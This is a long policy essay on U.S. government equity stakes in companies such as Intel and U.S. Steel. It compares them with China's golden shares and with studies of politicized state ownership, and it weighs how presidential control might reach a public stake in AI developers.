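The second Trump administration had equity deals with 40 companies by October 23, 2026, according to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026). Three weeks earlier, *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) had put the number at 34. Smitson thought one of the newest deals, a Pentagon stake in tungsten, looked like a golden share.

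These counts include some deals that have not made the government an owner. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once and includes pending deals and unexercised warrants. It excludes investments by the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which Congress authorized in 2018 to buy minority stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts deals instead of companies and lists 29, worth $26.5 billion.

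*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, July 2026) counts 30 deals across four agencies: 17 at the Commerce Department, seven at Defense, six at the DFC and two at Energy. The agency figures add up to 32, presumably because agencies share some deals. Only the DFC has clear authority from Congress to own equity, and Congress designed that authority for projects such as ports in developing countries.

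The Intel deal shows how a department can acquire shares without new approval from Congress. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump, activist investor in the White House*, a cash purchase would have needed such approval, so Trump offered Intel faster payment of money that Congress had already approved. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) called the deal a marked shift for a government that had long preferred grants and tax incentives to ownership.

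Intel shareholders have sued the company's board, the Commerce Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to undo the deal, Fortune (2026) reported in August. They argue that no law authorized it. If they win, investors will have reason to doubt the government's other stakes too. A new president would inherit this legal weakness along with the shares. The president could decline to defend a stake the administration wanted to drop, or ask Congress to approve one it wanted to keep.

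A new president might have trouble finding out what the government owns. Roytburg found no consolidated list. Private companies such as Vulcan Elements and xLight make no public securities filings. Nine quantum computing deals that the Commerce Department announced in one week were closer to outline term sheets than to signed contracts. Budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent and barely track what the shares are worth afterwards. The Intel stake grew from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, but the gain did not appear in any budget document.

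Poor records do the most harm when administrations change, because the officials who negotiated a deal may remember what the company promised, but their successors need it in writing. A new administration that arrives before the terms are settled could also demand voting rights or a board seat that the previous one never sought.

Congress supervised the government's last large portfolio more closely. When it created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program during the 2008 financial crisis, it set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and government auditors reviewed the program regularly. Even with this oversight, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what recipients did with the money. Roytburg found no comparable oversight for the current stakes.

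### The U.S. Steel golden share

The government obtained its golden share as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. Nippon offered $55 a share in December 2023, 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, as did President Joe Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and Trump, then a candidate.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviewed the purchase under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. The agencies could not agree on a remedy, so they left the decision to Biden, who blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025.

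Biden's order reserved the president's power to issue further orders, and Trump soon used it. In April he told CFIUS to review the purchase again. On June 13 he issued the White House order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, in which he affirmed Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security. But he concluded that an agreement with the companies could contain the threat, and he allowed the sale on condition that they sign one and comply with it. Trump reserved the same power, so the next president could try to reopen his decision as he had reopened Biden's.

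Nippon Steel wanted the government's special powers over U.S. Steel to end after three or four years, but Trump's officials refused, according to The Daily Upside. The government's golden share in the company lasts indefinitely and lets it appoint one director and veto certain decisions. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the full agreement is confidential, though Nippon Steel has disclosed its main provisions.

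The vetoes are public because they are in U.S. Steel's charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the clause the company filed in June 2025. Under the clause, any listed action the company takes without written consent has no legal force.

| What U.S. Steel may not do without consent | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Change its charter, with limited exceptions | No end date |
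| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay the investments agreed in the deal | No end date |
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant | June 18, 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell any other listed plant | June 18, 2035 |
| Reduce employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 |
| Disregard the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
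| Make a major purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| Sell steel, on average over six months, for less than 85% of a published market price | No end date |
| Accept direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Make major changes to where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States, with some exceptions | No end date |

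The veto over Granite City, an Illinois steelworks, is the only one the government is known to have used. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told the plant's 800 workers that the plant would stop operating in November but they would still be paid. Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick learned of the plan. AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) reported that he then warned Dave Burritt, the company's chief executive, that the administration would not allow the shutdown. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would keep supplying steel slabs to the plant "indefinitely."

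Keeping plants open was a stated purpose of the golden share, so this was not capture. But a warning from one cabinet secretary was apparently enough to change the company's plans. The Granite City veto will end in June 2027, while Trump is still in office. The next administration will inherit the veto over the other plants, and its commerce secretary could give a similar warning about any of them until 2035.

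### A veto held in Trump's name

U.S. Steel's charter names Trump personally. While he is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee." At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) notes that the charter does not mention future presidents.

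The White House gave a different account, telling the Associated Press that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is," according to Spotlight PA (2025). Under the charter's wording, though, the next president would have no personal veto, and U.S. Steel would seem to need consent from both departments instead of from the White House alone.

The Treasury and commerce secretaries' power to refuse consent probably won't restrain the next president much, because he will choose both secretaries and can dismiss them if they refuse his instructions. A secretary might still ask for legal advice or insist on a written record before refusing consent. That would slow the process somewhat, especially if the two disagreed, but it would not make either of them independent of the president.

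It is less clear what would happen to the government's director. S&P Global reported that U.S. Steel would issue the share to the U.S. government. But in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, dated November 20, Trump (2025) told the company that he held the share himself. He appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board and named William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, to exercise the vetoes.

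Trump wrote that both men would serve for as long as they worked for the government, unless he directed otherwise. Kimmitt's authority to act as Trump's designee should end with Trump's presidency, because the charter recognizes a designee only while Trump is in office. Shapiro's appointment has no such limit, so if he kept his government job, he might still be on the board when the next president took office, and the new administration would have to establish who had the right to replace him. The Harvard Law Review comment calls this a right to appoint an "independent director," but the president can easily influence a director who works for one of his departments.

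The same comment defends the share partly because it is flexible. Earlier CFIUS agreements typically set fixed limits on what a company could do, whereas U.S. Steel can try to persuade the government each time not to use its veto. That flexibility also makes a handover riskier. A new administration inherits any fixed limits its predecessor negotiated, but with a golden share it can decide the same request differently than its predecessor would have, without amending the agreement.

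A president could not easily obtain a share in an AI developer in the same way. Section 721 covers foreign investments, so it would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic only if a foreign investor were buying control or certain sensitive rights. Otherwise the company would have to agree to the share for some other reason, or Congress would have to require it.

### The Intel agreement

Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.87 billion in payments, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with securities regulators. The average price was $20.47 a share. The payments came from two subsidy programs, and the government's claim on the shares depends on which program paid for them.

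Intel received the first $5.7 billion when the deal closed on August 27, 2025, and issued 274.6 million shares to the department (Intel, 2025). It placed the other 158.7 million in escrow with a third party, which releases them to the department as Intel collects up to $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a Pentagon program for making chips.

If Intel has not collected all that money when its eligibility ends, for whatever reason, the department gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. Suppose *N* shares remain in escrow and Intel's share price is *P*. If the government makes all the payments, it receives shares worth *NP* for 20*N* dollars, a gain of *N*(*P* − 20). If it makes none, it receives shares worth *NP*/2 and pays nothing. The two gains are equal when *P* is $40, and below that price the government would make more money by withholding the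 payments.

The $42 billion value that Roytburg reported implied a price of about $97 per Intel share in July 2026, far above $40. An administration that cared only about the investment would therefore want to complete the payments. If the price fell sharply, a later administration would have a financial reason not to complete them, although it would still have to follow the Secure Enclave program's rules.

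The department also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrants expire in August 2030, so the next president will inherit them with about 19 months left. If nothing else changed, using them would raise the government's stake in Intel from 9.9% to about 14.6%.

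The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, and against any competing nominee or proposal. It does not have to cast a vote that would break the law, and it may vote as it wishes on proposals that would:

- make Intel violate the share agreement or the warrants;
- reject, unwind, end or otherwise materially harm Intel's relationship with the U.S. government;
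- materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government leaves the most room for argument. If shareholders proposed that Intel leave a defense program, the department could plainly vote against the proposal. An aggressive administration might also vote against a new slate of directors by claiming that they would damage the relationship, but it would usually have to vote with the board in a director election anyway. To help remove Intel's directors, it would have to show that keeping them would damage the relationship.

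The Commerce Department and Intel could renegotiate these terms. Intel's directors would have little reason to give up votes that help them keep their seats, but a president can use export rules, federal contracts and other tools to press them. The department can also amend the agreement by itself to comply with future changes in federal law. If Congress required federal agencies to vote their shares independently, for example, the department could presumably rewrite the voting clause without Intel's consent.

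Intel warned its shareholders that no other federal agency has promised to support the deal or refrain from challenging it, and that enforcement against the government is "inherently uncertain." The stake is passive because a contract restrains the government, which also has the power to regulate Intel.

The contract does make it harder to misuse a sale. Since August 2026 the department has been allowed to sell the shares it has received, but only through offerings to a broad group of investors. A president therefore could not have it sell the whole holding privately to an ally. But the agreement doesn't stop him from trading Intel shares himself. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment sharply raised the price. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust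 that holds his assets.

A passive stake also has a drawback for other shareholders, because the government must normally vote all its shares with the board. The shareholders suing Intel's directors also object to this voting clause. According to a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, the public had made a huge investment but had "no voice in how the company is run," and the deal would embolden the board. Someone who agrees with that letter might want a future commerce secretary to ask to vote the shares independently, but independent voting would remove the main protection against a meddling president.

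### What each party expects

Progressives looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election have begun to consider how they might use the stakes for their own goals (Mueller 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*). Daleep Singh, who was Biden's deputy national security adviser for international economics, favors a permanent system. "I think we have to institutionalize industrial policy. It's here to stay," he said in January (quoted in DeHaven).

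A permanent system could give the government professional managers and a full list of its holdings, both of which it lacks, without increasing political control. But it would also make the stakes harder to unwind for the next administration, which may not be Democratic.

Some conservatives fear that Democrats will use powers created by a Republican president. In *Trump's Corporate Stakes Are a Gift to the Next Democratic President*, published on October 23, 11 days before the Democrats won the midterm elections, DeHaven (2026) urged Republicans to end the government's ownership while they still had time. According to Axios, David Sacks had also opposed government stakes in AI companies, partly because of what the stakes could mean once Democrats were in power.

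Other Republicans have moved in the opposite direction. In June, the Cato Institute (2026) reported that some in Congress wanted to put equity stakes into law, and argued that the party's muted opposition to Trump's deals could help progressives gain the control over boardrooms they had long wanted. In *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, DeHaven (2026) highlighted a warning that a future government could use its ownership to pursue "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas in the marketplace." A law could restrict how officials use the stakes, but if it only authorized them, it would leave a future president's discretion intact and remove the legal doubts that now make the stakes easier to challenge.

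Trump's approach has critics on both the left and the right. The Nation (2026) reported that two Republican critics of Trump, Adam Kinzinger and Joe Scarborough, wanted to sell the stakes to private owners. Robert Reich, a left-wing economist who once supported industrial policy, compared Trump's approach to Nazism. Selling would be the surest way to keep a later president from misusing the shares. But it would also end the public's claim on any future gains, and a president in his last months could time the sale to suit his own interests.

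### Andrew Jackson and the Second Bank's directors

An American president inherited a large corporate stake nearly two centuries before Trump bought a stake in Intel. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for 20 years. The federal government owned a fifth of the Bank's stock and kept its money there. Each year, the president appointed five of the 25 directors with the Senate's consent, and private shareholders elected the other 20.

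Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, regarded the Second Bank of the United States as a dangerous concentration of private power. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew its charter. The government's directors could not outvote the others on the Bank's board, but they could report to him on what they saw there.

In 1833 the government-appointed directors of the Second Bank of the United States reported that Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president, had been spending its money on political publicity with little supervision. They also complained that the Bank had kept them off an important lending committee. President Andrew Jackson used their findings in a paper he read to his cabinet on September 18. He put the Bank's spending on printing and related items at about $80,000 over two years, and argued that the government should stop depositing its money there and use state banks instead. When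 Treasury Secretary William Duane refused to give the order, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave it.

Jackson's supporters could say that the directors had done their job as public representatives by exposing the misuse of money at a bank the public partly owned. His opponents saw them as informers for a president who had already decided to destroy the bank. Both descriptions fit, and a public representative who reported on an AI developer to a hostile White House could face the same dispute.

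The Senate, where Jackson's opponents had a majority, refused in early 1834 to confirm four of the directors for another term. Jackson defended their reports and nominated the same four again, and the Senate again rejected them. It also censured him over the deposits, but it could not make him return the government's money to the Bank. The Bank's federal charter expired in 1836, and in 1837, after Jackson's supporters had gained control of the Senate, it struck the censure from its record.

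## How governments elsewhere have used their shareholdings

Andrew Jackson's fight with the Second Bank is a single, unusual case, since few presidents set out to destroy a company their government partly owns. Other countries provide more evidence. China's government holds about 1% of subsidiaries of several large technology companies and gets a board seat in return. These stakes are the nearest foreign parallel to a small public stake in an AI developer. In countries where voters can change the government, most studies of state-owned banks and companies around elections have found that politicians use them to win votes or place allies, though the effects range from barely detectable to large.

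### China's 1% shares

China calls golden shares "special management shares." According to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), President Xi Jinping encouraged their use in 2013 so that media companies could raise private and foreign money without the state losing all its influence over them. In 2016, China's media regulator recommended that state investors take at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, ordered online news services to adopt the system.

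State investors then bought into mainland subsidiaries of the big platforms. Sayari, which analyzes corporate records, traced several of the purchases.

| Parent company | Date | State buyer | New director |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | April 2021 | A company that the internet regulator's fund partly owns | Wu Shugang, who had worked for the regulator |
| Kuaishou | Late 2022 | Beijing's city broadcaster | Shi Yesen, who shares a name with a former executive at a unit of the broadcaster |
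| Alibaba | January 2023 | A company that the regulator's fund wholly owns | Zhou Mo, who shares a name with an official at the regulator |
| Tencent | October 2023 | A company whose officers probably have ties to the regulator | Not identified |

The regulator's fund also holds 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network similar to X, so the regulator is a part-owner of the platforms it polices. Large state firms such as China Mobile back the vehicle that bought the Alibaba shares, according to The Edge Singapore.

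The ByteDance holding is the best documented. A 1% stake lets the state investor nominate one of the three directors at ByteDance's main Chinese unit, according to AsiaFundManagers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*. The unit's charter gives Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the division of profits. He also votes on who the group's top three executives are and what they are paid. AsiaFundManagers adds that he has some control over the content of ByteDance's media platforms.

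Two other directors could outvote Wu on any matter that doesn't require his consent, so his say is not necessarily a veto. Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance that the stakes in ByteDance and Sina, Weibo's parent, did give the government vetoes over important corporate decisions. Kuaishou, however, said the city broadcaster had no veto over its business. A 1% share may therefore carry much more power in one company than in another, and the Irish Times found it unclear what rights the government would gain in many of the deals.

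### What the share adds to the party's power

The Chinese government already had considerable power over these companies. It blocked the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers. In April 2018, three years before the state bought a stake in ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke-sharing app, and ByteDance's founder publicly apologized. ByteDance also had a Communist Party committee, whose secretary, Zhang Fuping, was the company's editor-in-chief. Oster and Osawa, reporting on the ByteDance stake, noted that Beijing had been seeking more influence over online media for years before the crackdown on technology companies.

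If ByteDance removes a video that officials dislike, the state's share may have had nothing to do with it. Sayari repeats press reports that the state bought into ByteDance to keep control of TikTok's algorithm after Trump tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business. But the Chinese government had a simpler way to keep control through export licensing, and in August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need a license for export.

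The share probably lets officials hear about a product while engineers are still designing it, and object to an executive or a merger that breaks no rule. Some companies may prefer a quiet objection in a boardroom to a public crackdown, which is more likely to frighten investors.

Direct evidence for any of this is scarce because the boards don't publish their minutes. Researchers also can't compare these companies with Chinese platforms free of political control, since every large platform answers to the same regulators and the same party.

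An American president has fewer ways to command a company than Xi Jinping does, so the same share would add more to the president's power.

### State money in Chinese AI developers

State investors also invest in Chinese technology companies to earn a return or to build up an industry. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how this money is changing the way new companies are financed. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). A Chinese AI company raising a large sum will find it hard to avoid these investors.

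DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is the most prominent recent example. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that founder Liang Wenfeng was leading the company's funding round himself. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

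If Liang has kept most of the votes, he can outvote the state institutions on any ordinary shareholder resolution. But DeepSeek could give a small investor a board seat by contract, as ByteDance's unit did.

DeepSeek's history also shows that the Chinese state hardly needs shares to control what a chatbot says about politics. In early 2025, when Liang's hedge fund was still financing the company, DeepSeek's chatbot already declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Chinese rules had required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

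### Lending before elections

Democracies offer firmer evidence than China because researchers can check whether state-owned firms behave differently from private competitors around elections. Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, did this by following the lending of banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, using the ten largest banks in most countries. He counted a bank as government-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it.

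Dinç then compared how much lending changed in election years at government-owned banks and at private banks. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between the banks, such as worse management at the government-owned ones. He also controlled for the state of each country's economy.

In the 19 emerging markets, private banks' loan growth was lower in election years than in other years by 3.1% of their total assets, while government-owned banks' loan growth was higher by 2.4% of theirs. The gap was therefore 5.5% of assets, which Dinç equates to about 11% of a government-owned bank's loans.

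More than half of that gap came from private banks lending less. Dinç found no rebound in their lending the following year to suggest that they had only been waiting to see who won. The gap persisted when he allowed for economic growth, inflation, budget deficits and exchange rates. It stayed positive but lost statistical significance in two alternative samples of banks.

Dinç found no such gap in the 17 developed economies. His estimate there was slightly below zero, but the margin of error ran from roughly −5% to +4% of assets, so a moderate effect could still exist. He points out that many government-owned banks in rich countries belong to regional or local governments, which would have more reason to lend before local elections than before national ones. The study also provides no direct evidence on the United States or Britain, because neither had a government-owned bank among its ten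 largest.

Carvalho's *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* traced the effects of political lending on jobs in Brazil. The country's national development bank helped finance projects that made up about 30% of its manufacturing investment. The president nominates the bank's chief executive and board, and can fire them at will. Carvalho used employment records from 1995 to 2005 to compare states whose governors were allied with the president to other states.

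In the allied states, large companies in industries the bank favored expanded employment by 6.6% to 10%, depending on the method. Most of the increase came one to two years before the governor ran for re-election. The bank's lending for projects in those states also rose, by about 27% over four years.

Several comparisons point to politics as the cause. Carvalho found no comparable expansion among companies in industries the bank did not favor, or among smaller companies, which relied less on its loans. He also found little effect where the governor had won the previous election easily and needed less help. Companies with plants in several states later grew less in the other states, so they had mostly moved jobs rather than added them. Carvalho estimates that these moves account for 18% to 36% of the jobs the companies created. However, he could see the bank's lending only by state, so he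 had to infer the bargain between the bank and each company.

Owning the lender was enough for the government to influence hiring at the companies that borrowed from it. Carvalho argues that a cheap loan is a useful favor because a politician can deliver it immediately, while a company may not trust him to keep a tax break in place for years. A president could try something similar through a public fund for data centers by offering developers better terms to build in a closely fought state.

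By contrast, Coleman and Feler (2014), in *Bank Ownership, Lending, and Local Economic Performance During the 2008-2010 Financial Crisis*, found no evidence that politics determined where Brazil's government banks lent during the crisis. Lending, production and employment rose in areas with many government banks relative to areas with few, because the government banks kept lending when private banks cut back.

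Both studies could be right. The crisis gave officials a good public reason to lend widely, and the effect Carvalho found is limited to certain states, industries and years. A case against government ownership based on his results would also need to count the jobs that government banks may have saved.

### Party strength and the price of a loan

Italy provides evidence from a rich country. *The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Sapienza, 2004) examined credit lines at 85 banks, about half of them state-owned, between 1991 and 1995. The banks shared a system that scored each company's risk of failure, so Sapienza could compare the interest rates state and private banks charged the same company, or two very similar ones. State banks charged 0.44 percentage points less, which saves the borrower €4,400 a year on a €1 million loan.

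The discount alone doesn't prove favoritism. State banks might have been helping companies that private banks neglected, or their managers might have priced loans badly. But companies with unused credit at private banks also got the discount, and large companies got a bigger one than small companies. The discount was also bigger for companies in the poorer south, which could reflect either regional aid or political patronage.

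Sapienza looked for political influence more directly by identifying the chairman's party at 36 state banks. Until 1993, a committee filled the banks' top posts, with parties weighted by their strength in parliament. In three meetings at the end of 1992, the committee appointed 131 chairmen, deputy chairmen and chief executives.

State banks charged slightly lower interest rates in provinces where the chairman's party was stronger. A one-standard-deviation rise in the party's share of the vote, a fairly typical difference between provinces, cut the rate by 0.02 percentage points, and by 0.035 points at banks that national politicians controlled.

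The largest difference was between Avellino, where the Christian Democrats won 52% of the vote, and Bolzano, where they won 7%. A bank with a Christian Democratic chairman charged 0.125 percentage points less in Avellino than in Bolzano, or €1,250 a year on a €1 million loan. Sapienza didn't know how the borrowers voted, so she may have missed some favors to individual supporters. Still, the party effect she could measure is much smaller than the overall discount.

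### Who keeps their job when the government changes

Politicians can also use their ownership powers to choose who runs a company. Ennser-Jedenastik (2014), in *Political Control and Managerial Survival in State-Owned Enterprises*, followed 1,671 managers at 87 Austrian public corporations between 1995 and 2010. Using a statistical model of managers' risk of losing their jobs over time, he found that their links to the governing parties, the opposition or individual ministers helped explain how long they lasted.

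He also studied how people got these jobs. In *Political Appointments to State-Owned Enterprises in Austria*, he examined 1,242 people whom governments had appointed to the management of companies majority-owned by the federal government. The parties in government, the party of the responsible minister, the size of the company and the importance of the post all helped predict which appointments were patronage.

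*Politically induced board turnover, ownership arrangements, and performance of SOEs* examined 200 state-owned companies in six countries of the former Yugoslavia from 2010 to 2014. It found that changes to their boards had political motives and did not follow from performance, as they would have if new ministers were replacing managers who had failed. Board changes at private companies did depend on performance.

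Replacing managers after an election is not always capture. Voters may have chosen a government because it promised to run the railways or the power company differently, and ministers need managers who will carry out the new policy. But a manager who expects to lose the job after the next election, or to keep it by pleasing a minister, has less reason to refuse an improper request.

Formal protection may not be enough to prevent this. South Korea had rules meant to insulate the heads of its state companies from politics, but *Political change and turnovers* (2019) found that changes in political leadership were associated with changes of chief executive at 18 of those companies between 2000 and 2015. The sample is small, and turnover might have been higher without the rules.

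### Small stakes in companies that aren't banks

None of the studies from democracies measured the effect of a holding as small as the 5% stake OpenAI has proposed giving the government. Dinç would have counted a bank with a 5% government stake as private. The Austrian study of patronage covered only majority state-owned companies, and Brazil's federal government owns all of the development bank.

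Governments may interfere less in companies when they own less of them. *Executive turnover in China's state-owned enterprises* found that, among listed companies under state control, those in which the state held relatively few shares judged their executives more on economic results and less on political performance. But companies in regulated industries gave more weight to political performance and less to economic results than other companies did, and governments increasingly regulate AI. The terms of a stake can also matter more than its size, as at ByteDance and Intel.

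It also matters whether an AI developer resembles a bank, because Dinç gives several reasons to expect more political interference at banks than at other state-owned companies. Outsiders can't easily tell a political loan from a commercial one, and its cost may not show until the borrower has to repay. Unlike a steelmaker, a bank deals with every industry, and control of credit helps politicians stay in power.

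AI developers have more of these features than most companies do. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a chatbot's answers had been changed for political or commercial reasons. Any harm might take years to show, and people in nearly every industry use the product. But a developer has fewer favors to hand out before an election. It could build a data center in a closely contested district or give a friendly company cheap access to its models, but it can't lend to thousands of local businesses.

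Strong courts may help less than hoped. Dinç found no effect in developed countries, but when he tested whether better institutions explained this, he could not detect that they did. *Doubling down political budget cycles*, by Asatryan, Christofzik and Nover, covers more than 10,500 companies owned by local governments in Germany, which has independent courts, and finds substantial election cycles in their investment.

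Courts can stop an unlawful order, but much of the conduct in these studies was probably lawful. For example, a city-owned company can finish a swimming pool just before an election, and a minister can appoint a chairman from his own party. Eight of the state banks in Sapienza's sample were involved in scandals in the 1990s, and several of their leaders resigned, but the scandals concerned fraud and bribery rather than slightly cheaper loans in politically friendly provinces.

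Politicians can also influence companies that the government doesn't own. Carvalho cites a study by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, which found that French chief executives with political connections created more jobs in closely contested regions near elections. Dinç points out that if politicians pressure private banks too, his comparison understates their total influence. For the same reason, a study that found no difference between AI developers with and without a government owner would not prove that the government had not influenced them.

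Such a study would be hard anyway. Dinç studied about 350 banks and Carvalho some 1,500 large companies, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models. Researchers could ask each developer's models the same political questions before and after an election. With only one or two companies in each group, though, they couldn't separate the effect of government pressure from that of a change in training or management.

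Averages across many years can also hide what a particular government did. If three administrations left a stake alone and a fourth abused it, the average effect might look small. *The Power of State Capitalism* argues that the effects of state intervention depend on the government's political ideology and on which aspect of company performance is measured.

Lawmakers can influence who sits on the boards of state-controlled companies. Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues (2025) studied an Italian reform that aimed to bring more women onto these boards and slow the revolving door between politics and business. The share of women rose, and the share of former politicians fell. But the law did not apply to companies in which public bodies held only a minority of the shares, and the study used those companies as its comparison group. An American law with the same limit would not cover Intel,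 or a 5% stake in OpenAI.

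## Who appoints and removes the public's representatives

An American president could control the public's votes in an AI company through the people who cast them. If he can dismiss them whenever he likes, he may never have to give an order, because they know they could lose their jobs for defying him. Congress has long tried to protect the leaders of some agencies from this pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for stated reasons. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection at one agency, with reasoning that threatens it at dozens of others. On the same day it upheld similar protection at the Federal Reserve, the central bank. No court has yet decided which ruling would apply to a commission that votes the public's shares. The answer affects how quickly a new president could take control of those votes.

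### How federal officials get their jobs and lose them

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms or rejects them. Congress may instead let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint inferior officers, who usually answer to another appointee. Congress may not appoint officers itself. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had picked four of the six voting members. It held that a commission chosen this way could gather information for Congress but could not enforce the law.

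The Constitution has no rule for removing officers other than impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that President Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court ruled against Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress then created a series of agencies whose leaders could be fired only for cause.

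### The ruling on the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2025, Donald Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued to challenge her removal.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. Officials who exercise that power must therefore answer to the president, he reasoned, and they do so only if the president can dismiss them. Roberts wrote that the Senate may reject the president's nominees, but Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work."

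The ruling depends on what counts as executive power. An agency has this power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The Court found that the FTC did so by writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and judging cases against them in its own hearings, and suing on behalf of the United States.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they objected that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, that the founders' views on it varied, and that the decision unsettled practice going back to 1887. They also predicted chaos in the lower courts, because the majority had left so much undecided.

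The majority left several questions open. It noted that some bodies Congress has chartered, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, have no executive power. It said the president's removal power might not cover some work traditionally done by officials outside the executive branch. It didn't decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers or the judges of specialized tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from removal. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join the passage on possible exceptions, so only five justices signed it.

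Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned about its effects. A company out of favor with the White House might escape an investigation by the communications regulator, he wrote, and then face an FTC rule against one of its longstanding practices. If the company is an AI developer with a public shareholder, the same president might also control a large part of the votes at its annual meeting.

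### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The other case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. He said she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. They held that courts may review a president's reasons for firing a governor, and that the governor must first receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. They also held that a president needs a substantial reason and may not use an accusation as a pretext for finding someone "more congenial."

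For-cause protection matters even when nobody is fired. Without it, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could become an excuse for dismissal, and a governor would have that in mind when deciding how to vote. A commissioner voting shares in an AI company would feel the same pressure.

The majority based the exception on history. The founders' generation created the First and Second Banks of the United States, which helped manage the currency and which the president did not control. The Court held that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition because it is also meant to keep monetary policy free of political interference. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The report suggests the Court may judge removal protections at other agencies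 by looking for similar examples from the founding era.

The federal government owned part of both the First and Second Banks of the United States, but neither bank supports the case for using an independent commission for a public stake in AI companies. Private shareholders chose every director of the First Bank and most directors of the Second, and the president could remove the few he appointed. The founders' generation kept politics out of these banks by giving private owners control, which is the opposite of what Sanders wants.

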